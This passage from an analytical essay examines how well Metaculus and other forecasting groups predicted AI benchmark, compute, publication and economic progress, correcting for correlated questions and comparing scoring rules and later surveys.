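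Larger crowds did not forecast more accurately in the tournament, which conflicts mildly with other research, including an analysis of a larger set of Metaculus questions. Prieto notes that differences in how long questions stayed open may have distorted that analysis, since questions open longer collect both more forecasters and more information. He also thinks the tournament's crowds, of roughly 25 to 100 people, were already so large that adding forecasters would hardly have helped. In the evidence he cites, the benefit levels off below 30 forecasters.

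The effects of crowd size and horizon are also hard to separate, because turnout fell by more than half between the first round and the last. The people who stayed may have been more skilled or more committed than those who left, which could have offset both the smaller crowd and the longer horizon.

### Thirty indicators, not 69 questions

Prieto's significance tests treat the 69 outcomes as independent. But many of the questions are about the same indicator on different dates, so their outcomes are related. The 32 benchmark questions cover 13 indicators, the 17 on publications cover six subjects, the 10 on the economy cover six measures, and the 10 on computing power cover five.

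A simple correction is to average the percentiles for each indicator and count each average once. The table compares the 95% intervals for the mean percentile, where 50 means no bias.

| Category | Counting every question | Counting each indicator once |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 52 to 74 | 45 to 79 |
| Computing power | 8 to 40 | 0 to 54 |
| Publications | 13 to 32 | 5 to 43 |
| Economy | 21 to 54 | 16 to 52 |

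After the correction, only the overestimate of publications is still significant. The interval for benchmarks, which barely excluded 50 before the correction, now comfortably includes it. The split between the 20 benchmark outcomes that beat the median and the 11 that fell short is no stronger as evidence. Even if the questions were independent and each outcome were equally likely to fall above or below the median, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

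The result for benchmarks also depends heavily on one game, Montezuma's Revenge. The answer was at the bottom of the range, so the percentile was zero both times. The January 2022 forecast had a median only 4% too high and the best log score in the tournament, so its percentile makes it look much worse than it was. Without this game, the interval for the other 12 benchmark indicators is 53 to 81, which excludes 50 again. But dropping the game entirely would tilt the result too far toward the view that the crowd was pessimistic, because the crowd did expect an enormous new record in its two-year forecast. The crowd probably underestimated benchmark progress, but the tournament did not establish that.

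The difference between categories is more robust. With one value per indicator, benchmarks are still about 38 percentile points above publications, 36 above computing power and 28 above the economy. In a regression like Prieto's, the p-values for publications and computing power stay below 0.01, and the economy's rises to about 0.02.

This correction is still incomplete because it doesn't account for different indicators moving together. The fall in technology shares affected two of the six economic indicators, though the rise in graphics-card prices affected only one of the five computing ones. The numbers of papers on language, vision and reinforcement learning all depend on how many people work in AI. The corrected intervals are therefore still too narrow, but working out by how much would require modelling these connections.

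The same correction weakens the claim that the crowd beat a flat distribution. With one average log score per indicator, the mean is 0.77 and the interval just includes zero, running from −0.03 to 1.56. This objection doesn't affect the finding of no overall bias, because repeated questions make it too easy to find a bias that isn't there, and the pooled test found none.

### Other AI questions on Metaculus

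The smaller, more select group that answered Metaculus's 2019–2020 series averaged 1.766 on its 11 resolved continuous questions, a lead of 1.07 over the tournament. With so few questions, that lead could easily be luck rather than skill: if the group's scores varied as much as the tournament's did, its average has a standard error of about 0.65. The questions and their ranges also differed.

Prieto found no bias in that series. Its 23 yes-or-no questions gave very weak evidence that forecasters were too cautious. His best estimate implies that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 85% of the time, but it is so uncertain that the forecasters may have been perfectly calibrated.

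An older analysis suggested that forecasters had overestimated AI progress, the opposite of what the tournament's benchmark results suggested. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organization Rethink Priorities, looked at 64 resolved AI questions. Of these, 41 were yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a certain date. The forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen in time, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, the probability of a result that low would be about 2.5%. Dillon warned that they were probably not independent, since the pace of AI progress would affect many of them at once, and he considered the evidence weak.

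On numerical questions, Dillon found overconfidence but no bias toward faster or slower progress. Of the 16 outcomes, eight showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower, but only two fell in the middle half of the forecast. The tournament's crowd did much better, with 31 of 69 outcomes in that range. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Dillon took each forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life, when forecasters had less information.

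Metaculus (2023) published the most favourable assessment, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, two months before Prieto's. Mühlbacher co-wrote it. It covers 152 resolved AI questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 continuous. Metaculus scored the continuous ones with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This turns a forecast into a yes-or-no question at every point in the range ("will the answer be 60 or less?"), squares the error on each and averages the results, so lower scores are better.

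| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Continuous questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing (50%, or a flat distribution) | 0.250 | 0.172 |

On the continuous questions, the crowd's error was 40% to 44% smaller than that of a flat distribution. Metaculus calculates that a difference this large had less than a 0.1% chance of arising by luck. That calculation overstates the certainty because it resamples questions individually, even though some cover the same indicator.

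This is only partly independent evidence, because Metaculus explicitly included the tournament's questions, which may make up most of the 88. The same forecasts can look much better on CRPS because it gives credit for being close. The June 2021 forecast for COCO, a narrow spike 1.34 points below the answer, had the worst log score of any benchmark forecast. If the range was 30 points wide, a spike that far off would have a CRPS of about 0.045, while a flat distribution would score 0.083 at best. The forecast would have been useful as a rough idea of the next year's record, but misleading about how large a surprise to prepare for.

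The Metaculus prediction, which Prieto used throughout, did slightly worse than the simple community prediction on continuous questions. Metaculus makes this aggregate more extreme to correct for human caution. One of the analysts explained in the Metaculus discussion that the crowd was already overconfident on its worst questions, so the adjustment made those forecasts worse. Prieto's choice of aggregate may therefore have made the tournament's crowd look less accurate than it was.

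### Whether forecasters underestimated benchmarks again

Mühlbacher asked how likely the benchmark bias was to continue. Prieto thought there was about an 80% chance that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He was less sure that it would keep doing so, though he wouldn't have bet on AI progress slowing down. The corrected figures support roughly his level of confidence.

Later contests mostly had the same bias. In the 2022 contest described above, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about four AI results and compared their probabilities with the outcomes.

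| Result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Participants expected too little change in some fields and too much in others. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they expected cheaper clean hydrogen and faster growth in carbon capture than actually occurred. The crowd in the Metaculus tournament also erred in both directions, as it was too pessimistic about benchmarks and too optimistic about most other things.

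The four results are again closely related, since they all depend on language models and two are about mathematics. Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind had also used MATH and MMLU, so the misses on those tests partly repeat an earlier surprise. At Metaculus, however, many of the largest underestimates were about images. The bias therefore appeared among different groups of forecasters and for different kinds of AI, which is better evidence than more questions about the same tests would be.

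More recently, in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

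That miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the 33% result was five problems and the 14% forecast was about two. Earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but a difference of about three problems is a small basis for estimating by how much.

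Not every group underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that included five benchmarks related to AI research and development, and finds the median forecast "on the money (for the most part)". Epoch AI describes the typical participant, with some simplification, as a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040. People who already expected fast progress were probably less likely to underestimate it. They also forecast only about a year ahead, after several years in which other forecasters had been too cautious.
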